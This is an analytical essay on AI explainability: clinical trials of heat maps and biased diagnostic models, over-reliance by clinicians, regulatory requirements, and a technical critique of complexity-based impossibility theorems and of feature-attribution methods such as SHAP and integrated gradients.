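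Suppose a program reports that a patient probably has pneumonia, and its heat map shows a red patch over the lower part of the right lung. The doctor sees cloudy tissue there and concludes that the program detected it. But a heat map, which is a kind of saliency map, shows only that this region influenced the output. The program might have responded to the edge of a rib, a wire or the contrast of the image at that spot. Grote says that such maps show clinicians "where to look but not what to see". The doctor supplied the reason herself. Ghassemi and colleagues call this the interpretability gap. Doctors are likely to fill it with whatever they would have looked for, which makes the program seem to reason as they do.

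Heat maps may mark the wrong location too. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that they were consistently worse than radiologists at locating signs of disease on chest X-rays. Grote describes a more basic test, in which Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of a trained network with maps of an untrained one. The maps often didn't differ, so they could not have been showing what the trained network had learned.

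Cinà and colleagues reply that the gap is mostly a problem with images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. If an explanation of a prediction from health records picks out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor knows what those are and can consider whether they make sense as reasons. The gap is smaller in this case, but the doctor still has to guess how the program combined the two numbers.

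In a 2020 talk, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi still recommended explanations for audits that look for bias and other flaws. She argued that doctors at the bedside need instead to know when the program is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data included few patients like the one being treated. She also reported that experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but that it influenced their decisions as much as it influenced novices'. Doctors who say they are sceptical of AI may therefore be no better protected from bad advice.

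### A trial with deliberately biased models

If explanations protect patients, clinicians who see explanations should be less likely to be misled by a faulty program. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

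Each clinician assessed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see a heat map for each X-ray. The accuracy figures in this table for the four groups with AI are the baseline plus the reported change.

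| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model and heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model and heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased models, and this difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have undone more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were with no AI.

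This result weakens the case for heat maps because the maps contained evidence of the model's flaw. For patients over 80, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so a clinician could in principle have noticed that the model was relying on bones to diagnose a lung infection. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means, and a coloured patch over a rib doesn't make clear that the model is using the patient's age. A sentence stating this might have worked better, but the trial tested only image explanations, and it used written cases instead of patients on a ward.

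### When explanations make people agree

Later studies of heat maps have mostly had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review from 2026, found that clinicians generally rate heat maps well in questionnaires but that the most rigorous studies are less favourable. In one, 35 neurosurgeons made the right diagnosis 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The review reports that 31% of the decisions surgeons changed because of the explanations were changed for the worse or were otherwise incorrect. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), about half of physicians trusted false AI diagnoses whichever kind of explanation came with them. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. The best format, a box around the finding together with a written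 report, still led to 32% false and 20% partly false diagnoses. Each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis per format, so small differences between formats don't mean much.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians were more likely to agree with a language model when it cited a published source, whether the model was right or wrong. The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. When they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if it gave a citation and 34% of the time if it didn't. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 35% of the time with a citation and 92% of the time without one.

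On those figures, a citation gains 43 percentage points when the model is right and loses 57 when it is wrong. It therefore improves decisions only if the model is right in more than 57% of the disagreements in which one side has the correct answer. A hospital can test whether its model meets that standard, and the case for using citations then depends on the result.

Some evidence is more favourable to explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which clinicians given explanations were better at agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but gave experts no significant benefit. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation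 can make a clinician and an AI more accurate together. Some explanations probably do improve accuracy for some users, but a hospital would need a trial to find out whether a new one does.

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten UK specialists staged lung cancers with a simulated AI. They said that all three kinds of explanation made them more willing to adopt it, but this doesn't show that the explanations would help them use it more safely.

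### What a test can miss

The perfect run on 3,000 patients justified confidence only about patients from the same population. Grote thinks London's comparison with drugs fails on this point. Researchers often assume that a drug will have the same effect on ordinary patients as it had in a trial, provided the trial included people like them. But a program can do worse at another hospital in the same city because the cameras or the patients differ. His example is a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development. When clinics in Thailand used it, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

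A hidden shortcut can be harder to spot because it can raise a test score, as the word "Posting" did for the message sorter. If most X-rays of people with COVID-19 come from one hospital and most of the others come from a second, a network can do well on held-out X-rays from both by learning to tell the hospitals apart. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that many networks for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays had high accuracy but relied on cues such as text markers, the edges of the image and the position of patients' shoulders. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* notes that they found this using explanation methods, including saliency maps. The maps were useful here because researchers had many images and plenty of time to look for faults in a model, which is the kind of audit Ghassemi favours.

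The same article describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of patient records. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was one of its strong predictors. The association was presumably real, like the pneumonia model's link with asthma, because families and staff call a priest when they expect a death. If visiting habits changed, the model could misjudge patients' chances of survival and lead doctors to act too late.

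Testing at other hospitals could have revealed that something was wrong with such models. *Mask of Truth* observes that networks relying on irrelevant parts of medical images tend to do poorly on external data. But a fall in accuracy doesn't show engineers what to fix. Cinà and colleagues add that trials are slow and expensive and often fail, so it makes sense to discard implausible models before running one. They consider the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy. They also dislike the comparison with drugs, because hospitals let only trained specialists operate complicated equipment such as X-ray machines, partly because someone has to recognize when it goes wrong.

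Tests of the program alone also leave out the people who use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Real programs may make fewer errors than this simulated one, but a good record could lead doctors to stop looking for errors, making the remaining ones more dangerous. A trial in which clinicians use the program on real patients would capture this harm, unlike a test of the program alone on stored images.

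### Grote's conditional defence of readable models

Grote concludes that the most promising approach in medicine is to build models that are interpretable from the start. He distinguishes a strong version, which uses simple models such as short decision trees, from a moderate version, which adds readable parts to a neural network. He doubts that the strong version can match neural networks on medical images, so he mainly defends the moderate one.

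His main example is a mammogram network by Barnett, Rudin and others, which compares the edges of lesions with prototypes, much as Rudin's bird classifier does with heads and feathers. Radiologists marked those edges on some of the training images, and the training penalized the network for using anything irrelevant. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Radiologists reached 0.91 and the network about 0.84.

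Grote admits that it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have done on the same task, and that nobody had shown that doctors make fewer mistakes with this one. He also accepts that better black boxes could overturn the empirical part of his case. The choice would then be between a program that usually performs superbly but can fail badly and one whose behaviour is better understood and more stable. He prefers the second because wrong diagnoses do so much harm. London would presumably want a trial to demonstrate that stability, which is compatible with Grote's position.

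The methods in this dispute find different faults, so a hospital that relies on only one of them will miss some.

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test on held-out records from the same hospitals | Frequent errors on similar patients | Shortcuts that those records share |
| Test at other hospitals | Failures due to different patients or equipment | The cause of a failure, and conditions at hospitals outside the test |
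| Randomized trial with clinicians | Whether patients do better, including harm from over-reliance | Rare errors, and changes after the trial |
| Heat maps that developers study across many images | Obvious shortcuts, such as text markers | A wrong reason inside a plausible region |
| Heat map that a clinician sees for one patient | A clearly irrelevant region, if the clinician recognizes it | Most of the bias in Jabbour and colleagues' trial |
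| Readable model | Implausible rules, before anyone uses them | Errors in the data, and faults in any layers that remain unreadable |
| Monitoring after introduction | Falling accuracy as patients or practices change | Harm that occurs before the trend is clear |

### What medical regulators ask for

Regulators ask for both testing and explanation. Grote reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies machine learning models as medical devices, in a similar category to ultrasound and X-ray machines, so they go through the same evaluation. This is close to what London recommends. But the University of Michigan notes that the FDA, in its guidance, also calls on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review the reasoning behind its output.

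Cinà and colleagues point to Europe's Medical Device Regulation, which governs how manufacturers and hospitals train a device's users. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* interprets the EU's AI Act as requiring any AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users. The same article warns of a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of incorrect advice creates undeserved trust in the system.

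Jabbour and colleagues ran their trial partly because regulators had presented explanations as a way to limit the harm from a model's errors. In the trial, heat maps did not clearly limit that harm. A regulator could respond by requiring manufacturers to test the explanation as well as the model, by showing both to clinicians and including some wrong predictions. Cinà and colleagues would also let the requirement for an explanation depend on the task. A program that reconstructs scans faster might not need one, while a program that predicts a patient's risk of complications might need one if doctors are supposed to evaluate the reasons for the risk.

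## Must a simpler explanation be a less accurate one?

Gilpin and colleagues claimed that interpretability and completeness are hard to achieve together, but they didn't prove it. Two later papers try to prove it, using Kolmogorov complexity to measure simplicity. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong somewhere. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that a system that performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both exact and short.

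### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A lending rule that approves everyone has very low complexity, because a few characters of code can compute it. A table of a thousand unrelated decisions has a complexity of about a thousand bits, one for each decision. The choice of programming language makes little difference, because a program written in one language can run in another with a translator of fixed length in front of it.

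This measure counts an explanation as simple if any short program gives the same outputs, so the explanation doesn't have to be a decision tree or a straight line. However, no general method can calculate K. Someone who finds a short program knows that K is no larger than its length, but someone who doesn't find one may just not have looked hard enough.

A function can have a low K and still be hard for a person to understand, so Rao goes too far in taking K to correspond to the minimal cognitive resources that understanding it requires. Suppose a bank's network has a million parameters of 32 bits each, so that the printout has 32 million bits. The bank could instead specify the network by the training program, the records of past borrowers and the seed of the random number generator. If these come to 5 million bits, K is at most about 5 million. This shorter description is exact, but without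 running the training, a reader would learn almost nothing from it about who gets a loan. K also ignores running time, so a program that takes a century to finish can count as simple.

A short description may therefore be unreadable. The two papers rely on the more plausible claim that a readable explanation has to be short. Rao also assumes that an explanation is a function with the same inputs and outputs as the model. A proxy fits this definition, but a heat map or a single counterfactual doesn't, because it doesn't give an output for every input.

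### One guaranteed disagreement

Rao's "complexity gap theorem" is easy to prove. Let f be the model and g an explanation with K(g) < K(f). If g gave the same output as f for every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g), contradicting the assumption. So f and g must disagree on at least one input. (Rao requires K(g) to be smaller by some constant, but the proof works without the constant if both complexities are defined using the same machine.) Rudin made much the same argument informally when she pointed out that a perfect explanation would make the black box redundant.

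The theorem guarantees only one disagreement between an explanation and the system it explains. If a bank could receive a million possible applications, an explanation that is right about 999,999 of them is consistent with the theorem. The remaining application might describe someone who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old who has spent thirty years in one job. Rao tries to rule this out by arguing that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero even when some inputs never occur. But a network could follow a simple rule for everyone who could apply and do something very complicated for impossible applicants. The rule would then be a much simpler explanation of the network, with an average error of zero over real applicants.

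Another of Rao's theorems shows that an explanation's largest error must be at least the smallest gap between one of the model's outputs and any different output. If the outputs are 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", the smallest gap is 1, so the bound only restates that the explanation is wrong at least once. If the output is a probability that can take any value between 0 and 1, different outputs can be arbitrarily close, so the bound is zero. In both cases, the bound does not depend on how much simpler the explanation is than the model, so it is the same for a one-line summary of a huge network as for a thousand-page one.

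### A bank with 1,024 possible applicants

To see how much accuracy a short explanation loses, suppose a bank bases its lending decisions only on each applicant's answers to ten yes/no questions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the bank's lending rule is a table with a "yes" or "no" for each set.

Suppose first that the bank filled in the table by tossing a coin 1,024 times. The result could be any of 2¹⁰²⁴ tables. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ programs shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be described by a program that short. An exact explanation of this bank's rule will almost certainly need about 1,024 bits.

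Allowing mistakes makes the explanation shorter. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded to study compression with errors, puts the necessary length at about

1,024 × (1 − h(D)) bits,

where D is the share of applicants that the explanation gets wrong and h is the binary entropy,

h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

The formula comes from counting. An explanation that is allowed to be wrong about a share D of applicants can stand for every table that differs from it in at most that share of entries, which is roughly 2 to the power of 1,024 × h(D) tables. Covering all 2¹⁰²⁴ tables therefore requires about 2 to the power of 1,024 × (1 − h(D)) different explanations, and specifying one of them takes about 1,024 × (1 − h(D)) bits.

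| Share of applicants the explanation gets wrong | Approximate length for a coin-toss rule |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 bits |
| 1% | 941 bits |
| 5% | 731 bits |
| 10% | 544 bits |
| 25% | 193 bits |
| 40% | 30 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

The trade-off is unavoidable for this bank. A thousand bits isn't much, but the length doubles with each extra question. If the bank asked thirty questions, even an explanation that was wrong about 10% of applicants would need about 570 million bits.

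Suppose a second bank asks the same ten questions and approves everyone who answers "yes" to at least six. It approves 386 of the 1,024 possible applicants, and this one-sentence rule explains every decision exactly. The rule would be just as short with thirty questions, and it would also be a complete explanation of a million-parameter network that had learned it.

A designer who insists on the wrong form of explanation can still face a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. A decision tree for the second bank's rule needs at least 462 endpoints, because each of the 210 applicants with exactly six "yes" answers and each of the 252 with exactly five needs a separate one. Someone who allowed only twenty endpoints would have to accept errors and might conclude that the rule was too complex to explain. Similarly, no finite number of straight-line rules describes the x² lender's program exactly.

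A real lending network probably falls somewhere between the two banks. Rao links the length of an explanation to Shannon's curve, but that curve is an average for a random source, like the coin. *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* finds that individual objects can have curves of many shapes. Objects from a random source usually have curves close to Shannon's, but some objects have very different curves. We therefore can't use the table above to work out how long an explanation of a particular network must be.

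Ordinary compression software can give an upper estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest exact description of some data. *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* uses the size of the compressed file in its place. A bank could compress its table of decisions in this way. If the file shrank a lot, the bank's rule would have an exact description shorter than the table. If it didn't, the software might have missed the pattern.

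### A mistake in the theorem about random rules

Rao claims that coin-toss rules are much harder to explain than the table suggests. One of the paper's theorems is that, for a random rule with n yes/no questions, every explanation of up to about 2ⁿ − n bits will almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of inputs. With ten questions, that limit is about 1,014 bits, which is 99% of the length of the full table.

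This can't be right, because there is an easy way to do better. List the bank's decisions for the first 768 applicants, three quarters of the table. For the remaining 256, always give whichever answer is more common among them, which takes one more bit to record. The explanation is now right about the first 768 and wrong about at most half of the rest, so its error rate is at most 12.5%. It takes 769 bits, plus a short fixed program to read the list. The fixed program can't rescue the theorem either. With twenty questions, the same method saves more than 260,000 bits compared with the full table, far more than such a program would need. (The method is also wasteful, since rate-distortion theory suggests that about 467 bits are enough for 12.5% with ten questions.)

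The proof goes wrong near the end. It shows that an explanation chosen before the coin tosses has a chance of at most e to the power of −2ⁿ/8 of matching at least three quarters of the table. With ten questions, this is about 2⁻¹⁸⁵. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ explanations of at most k bits, so adding up their chances (a step called a union bound) shows that the chance that any of them does so well is less than 2ᵏ⁺¹ × 2⁻¹⁸⁵. For k = 1,014, this bound is about 2⁸³⁰, which rules nothing out because a probability is never more than 1.

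Rao writes that the small factor dominates the large one, but this is true only while k is below roughly 0.18 × 2ⁿ, or 185 bits with ten questions. The theorem holds up to about that length, which is close to the 193 bits in the table. Longer explanations of a random rule can be wrong about far fewer than a quarter of applicants.

### Suzuki and Wang's four conditions

Suzuki and Wang's theorem is meant to show that no system can at once work in a complex environment, perform well, and have an explanation that is both interpretable to people and completely faithful. Earlier impossibility results, such as Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about feature attributions, usually covered one kind of explanation, whereas this one covers any explanation that a computer could interpret.

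The theorem applies to systems that assign probabilities to outputs, as language models do. Q(y | x) is the probability that the system gives output y for input x. Suzuki and Wang measure performance by −log Q(y | x) for the right output y. With logarithms to base 2, this is 0 if the right output has probability 1 and about 10 if it has probability 1/1000. An explanation e is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the system's probabilities to any precision. This is perfect fidelity, since it concerns only outputs. Suzuki and Wang use the explanation's length as a stand-in for interpretability, because people can't read or remember very long texts. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output y from input x, and the environment is complex if C(y | x) is large on average.

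For any input x, output y and completely faithful explanation e of how the system responds to x, they prove that

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the most bits any character takes up, and c is a constant that is the same for every system, input and output. If we ignore the constant and the small logarithmic term, the inequality means that the system's uncertainty about the right output and the length of the explanation must add up to at least the complexity of that output. The same is true of averages over many inputs.

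The proof turns an explanation e into a program. A computer can use e to calculate the system's probabilities, then use a standard code that assigns shorter codewords to likelier outputs. The codeword for y takes about −log Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the codeword together are enough to produce y from x, so their combined length can't be much less than C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that does so.

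Suppose the right output is a particular passage of 10,000 bits with no pattern in it. If the system gives the passage a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, naming it takes about 2,000 bits, and the explanation has to supply roughly the other 8,000. But a complex output doesn't always require a long explanation. If the task is to print 10,000 fresh coin tosses, even the best system can give each sequence a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Naming the sequence then takes 10,000 bits, which accounts for all the complexity, so "it tosses a coin 10,000 times" is a complete explanation of the system.

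The inequality gives no useful bound for yes/no decisions. One short program prints "yes" and another prints "no", whatever the applicant's details, so C(y | x) can never exceed a small constant. An explanation of a few characters could therefore satisfy the inequality however complicated the bank's rule was, even for the coin-toss rule, which takes about 1,024 bits to explain exactly and in full. Nor is the bound useful for a parole decision, or for a program that labels a tumour benign or malignant.

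Longer outputs have a similar problem. A program can always print the output word for word, so C(y | x) is never much greater than the length of y. For a chatbot's 500-word answer, the inequality therefore doesn't require an explanation much longer than 500 words, which would take about two minutes to read at the 238 words a minute that Suzuki and Wang cite.

By one estimate, a person reading day and night would need about 14 years to read the seven billion parameters of a small language model, at 8 bits each. The inequality doesn't show that an exact explanation of the model's answer to one question must be nearly that long.

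It becomes more informative if we treat many questions as a single input. Suppose a system receives all 1,024 applicants at once and has to reproduce the coin-toss bank's decisions. The right output is now the whole table, which has a complexity of about 1,024 bits. If the system always gets it right, a completely faithful explanation also needs about 1,024 bits. Similarly, an exact explanation of a chatbot that can correctly answer a million unrelated factual questions has to contain those million facts in some form. This supports Suzuki and Wang's advice to give up on complete faithfulness for large language models and explain the parts of their behaviour that matter for a particular use.

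A long explanation can still be useful. A telephone directory is long, and no short rule generates its numbers, but people use it easily because they look up one entry at a time. To the objection that a long explanation might be readable if it is regular, Suzuki and Wang reply that a regular explanation would have a short equivalent. This is true of a million repetitions of "01" but not of a directory.

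### How much of the difficulty comes from exactness

An appendix to Suzuki and Wang's paper gives a result more favourable to short explanations than their main theorem. They first considered measuring the environment by the complexity of the true probability distribution, which an ideal system would match. They prove that a system with an explanation much shorter than this complexity can't be perfect. But they also prove that a system can be arbitrarily close to perfect and have an explanation shorter than this complexity by any margin.

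One construction starts with a simple distribution and moves a tiny amount of probability from one output to another whose name takes an enormous number of bits to write down. An exact description of the new distribution has to identify that second output, so it must be very long. A system that ignores the change has a short explanation and performs almost as well.

The same example can be used to compare explanations of a single system. If the system included the tiny change, an explanation could leave it out and still be almost exactly right about the system's probabilities. The last small gain in accuracy may add more complexity than all the earlier gains combined. Suzuki and Wang's main theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to completely faithful explanations. They leave the limits on less faithful ones to future work.

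### What remains possible for trained models

The sound parts of the two papers limit exact summaries of a whole system whose behaviour has no short description. Neither paper measures whether any trained model has such behaviour. Rao suggests that complex systems may behave like random functions for some inputs, and Suzuki and Wang hypothesise that no short program will match large language models at tasks such as writing text. They point to the long history of failed attempts before large models arrived. This history is some evidence that language tasks need long programs, but much weaker evidence that lending decisions do.

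A coin-toss rule is a poor model of a trained network in at least one respect. Someone who has seen the coin-toss bank's decisions about 700 applicants can do no better than chance on the other 324. A network that predicts whether borrowers it wasn't trained on will repay must have learned some regularity. But it may also have learned thousands of quirks from noise in the records, and those might be hard to compress. The success of rule lists on the Broward County data doesn't show whether such quirks can be compressed, because equally accurate models can disagree about individual defendants.

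Even an incompressible rule can have short, exact local explanations. When the coin-toss bank turns a woman down, its table contains ten entries that differ from hers in one answer, so the bank needs only ten bits to tell her which single changes would get her the loan. Covering every combination of up to two changes takes 55 bits, and up to three takes 175. These explanations are short because they cover few applicants, and they quickly get longer as they cover more.

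Rao's theorem about local explanations concerns smooth models, whose output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. One can explain such a model to within an error of δ by dividing the inputs into a grid of small cells and listing one output for each cell. With d features, the number of cells grows like (L/δ)ᵈ, a problem known as the "curse of dimensionality". Ten divisions per feature give a thousand cells with three features and ten billion with ten. Rao claims that if the explanation covers only inputs within a distance r of one person's, its length grows only like the logarithm of Lr/δ.

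The claim is correct for very small neighbourhoods, because if r is at most δ/L, the output barely changes and a single number is enough. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof describes a program that finds which of about (Lr/δ)ᵈ small regions contains the input and returns the output for that region. The proof includes the bits needed to specify r, δ and L, but not the bits needed to store the outputs. If Lr/δ is 10 and there are ten features, the program may need to store ten billion outputs.

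The part of the theorem that still holds isn't very helpful to an applicant. For the x² lender, L is 2, so the theorem guarantees an explanation accurate to within 0.01 only for debt ratios within 0.005 of hers. She would learn only that people almost identical to her have almost the same risk. The tangent is accurate to within 0.01 over a range twenty times as wide, but that is because the program's curve happens to be nearly straight there.

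The grid for the whole model also gives only an upper limit on the length of an explanation, and many smooth models have much shorter ones. A model that gives everyone a risk of 0.5 is smooth, and one line explains it perfectly, so the lower bound that Rao claims for every smooth model does not hold for all of them. It might still hold for the worst cases, because the same kind of counting as for the coin-toss bank shows that some smooth models need very long explanations. Rao is more optimistic about data that occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. If a smooth model has 1,000 features but real inputs lie close to a surface with ten dimensions, the exponent in the grid is about 10 instead of 1,000.

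### The regulatory trilemma

According to Rao's "regulatory impossibility" theorem, no framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible explanation error. Regulators would have to limit how complex models can be, tolerate errors in explanations or accept explanations that people can't understand.

The proof depends on the earlier bound on the worst error. Rao says this bound becomes non-negligible as models become more complex, but it doesn't grow with the model's complexity. It implies only that if a model is too complex for a person to fully understand, any explanation simple enough for a person will be wrong at least once. A regulator might regard one mistake in a million applicants as negligible.

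The proof also wrongly assumes that capability requires complexity. A calculator multiplies numbers that no person could multiply in their head, and its rule fits on a page. The coin-toss bank has a far more complex rule for its size but can't do anything useful. Capable systems may well tend to be complex, especially if they have to know many facts, but that is a claim about particular systems, which a theorem about program lengths can't establish.

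A weaker version of Rao's point is true by definition. If a regulator demands an explanation of at most k bits with an error of at most δ, but every explanation that accurate is longer than k bits, nobody can comply. Rao therefore recommends that regulators state how much error they will accept and for what purpose. This is good advice even without the impossibility theorem. Rao also suggests that the EU's AI Act may be contradictory because it requires accurate systems whose output users can interpret. The theorems don't support this, because a system can be accurate while its explanation is only approximate.

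Rao also proposes that regulators assess whether an explanation requirement is mathematically feasible before they impose it. A bank can show that a requirement is feasible by producing a short rule and counting how often it disagrees with the network. But if a bank says that no such rule exists for its network, the regulator usually can't confirm it, because there is no general way to prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

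## Why an exact account of one decision can fail to predict the next

An exact explanation of one decision can be short even if no short explanation of the whole system exists. Feature attributions are probably the most common such explanations. Two popular methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, divide a score among the features so that the shares add up exactly. But someone who knows every share may still be unable to predict how the output would change if, for example, a loan applicant earned more.

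### How SHAP divides a score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. Here the features are the members. SHAP starts with none of the applicant's features known, reveals them one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The attribution to feature i is

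φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a lender rates an applicant's income and job record, and her score is the lower of the two ratings. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to compare the two methods. The applicant's income is rated 1 and her job record 3. The reference applicant has 0 for both, and any feature not yet known keeps the reference value.

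| Order | Income adds | Job record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then job record | 0 | 1 |
| Job record, then income | 1 | 0 |
| Average (the SHAP values) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the method reveals income first, the score stays at 0 because the job rating is still 0. In either order, the changes add up to the full difference of 1, so the averages do too. SHAP therefore has the sum-to-output property, which Lundberg and Lee call "local accuracy". Twenty features have about a million subsets, so programs usually estimate the values, for example with a version of LIME that weights its altered copies differently.

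### How integrated gradients divides it

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, changes all the features together. It moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the applicant's details x and tracks how steeply the output F responds to each feature along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The number α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. In the lender's case, the ratings on this line are α for income and 3α for the job record, so income is always lower. The slope is therefore 1 for income and 0 for the job record, and the attributions are (1 − 0) · 1 = 1 and (3 − 0) · 0 = 0. These also add up to 1. The property holds in general because each small step along the line changes the output by the sum of each feature's slope times its movement, and these changes add up to the whole difference in output.

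SHAP and integrated gradients give different answers about the same score, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one. Each has a claim to be the only method that meets certain conditions. Lundberg and Lee prove this for SHAP with three conditions, including local accuracy. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and offer four sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients meets. These results do not help an applicant choose between the methods, because none of the conditions requires the attributions to predict the output for a changed input.

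### Two models with the same attribution

The problem is easiest to see in a model with one feature, income. The model gives a score of 0.40 at a reference income of 20 (in thousands) and 0.70 at the applicant's income of 50. Because income is the only feature, both methods must attribute the full difference of +0.30 to it. The three invented models below all give these two scores.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
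|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the reference income of 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Score at the applicant's income of 50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Score at 60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Attribution to income | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| Effect of earning 10 more | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.10 |

The attribution is exact and identical for models A and B, so it can't show which one the bank has. But a raise would help the applicant under A and hurt her under B. A person who reads "+0.30" and expects a raise to help is probably assuming that the score rises in a straight line with income. That assumption spreads the +0.30 evenly over 30 units of income, or 0.01 per unit, which correctly predicts a score of 0.80 for model A but is badly wrong for model B.

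Model C responds to a raise exactly as A does, but its attribution is negative because of how it scores somebody who earns 20. *VARSHAP* (2025) cites a formal version of this result, that SHAP and integrated gradients can give arbitrarily different attributions for models that behave identically near the input. It proposes a more local method in response.

The attribution leaves out the drop because it explains one decision, not how the model behaves on other inputs. These failures don't come from the limits on short explanations of complex systems, since model B could be written in one line and anyone could see the drop by reading it.

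### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem is general. Its theorem applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear, such as SHAP or integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and the average output over a set of reference inputs. It is linear, roughly, if it can treat each feature's curve separately when a model just adds up one curve per feature. The theorem also assumes that the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks easily are, and that the reference inputs are not all in the small region that the question is about.

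Suppose someone looks at an attribution and has to answer whether a raise of 10 would increase the score. For every model under which it would, there is some chance that they correctly answer "yes", and their sensitivity is the lowest of these chances. Their specificity is the lowest chance of a correct "no" among the models under which it wouldn't. The theorem states that, for any way of turning attributions into answers,

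sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A person who ignores the attribution and answers "yes" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues are referring to this baseline when they write that a method can fail to improve on random guessing.

Models A and B show why the theorem is true. They produce the same attribution, so anyone who answers "yes" to +0.30 with probability q will be right about A with probability q and right about B with probability 1 − q. The lowest chance of being right is therefore at most q across models where the correct answer is "yes" and at most 1 − q across models where it is "no", so the two can't add up to more than 1. The general proof has to establish that such a pair exists. If the class of models is varied enough, it always contains two that differ in the region the question is about and offset that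 difference elsewhere, so their attributions match. Linearity matters when there are several features, because without it a method could give both models the same total but divide it differently among the features.

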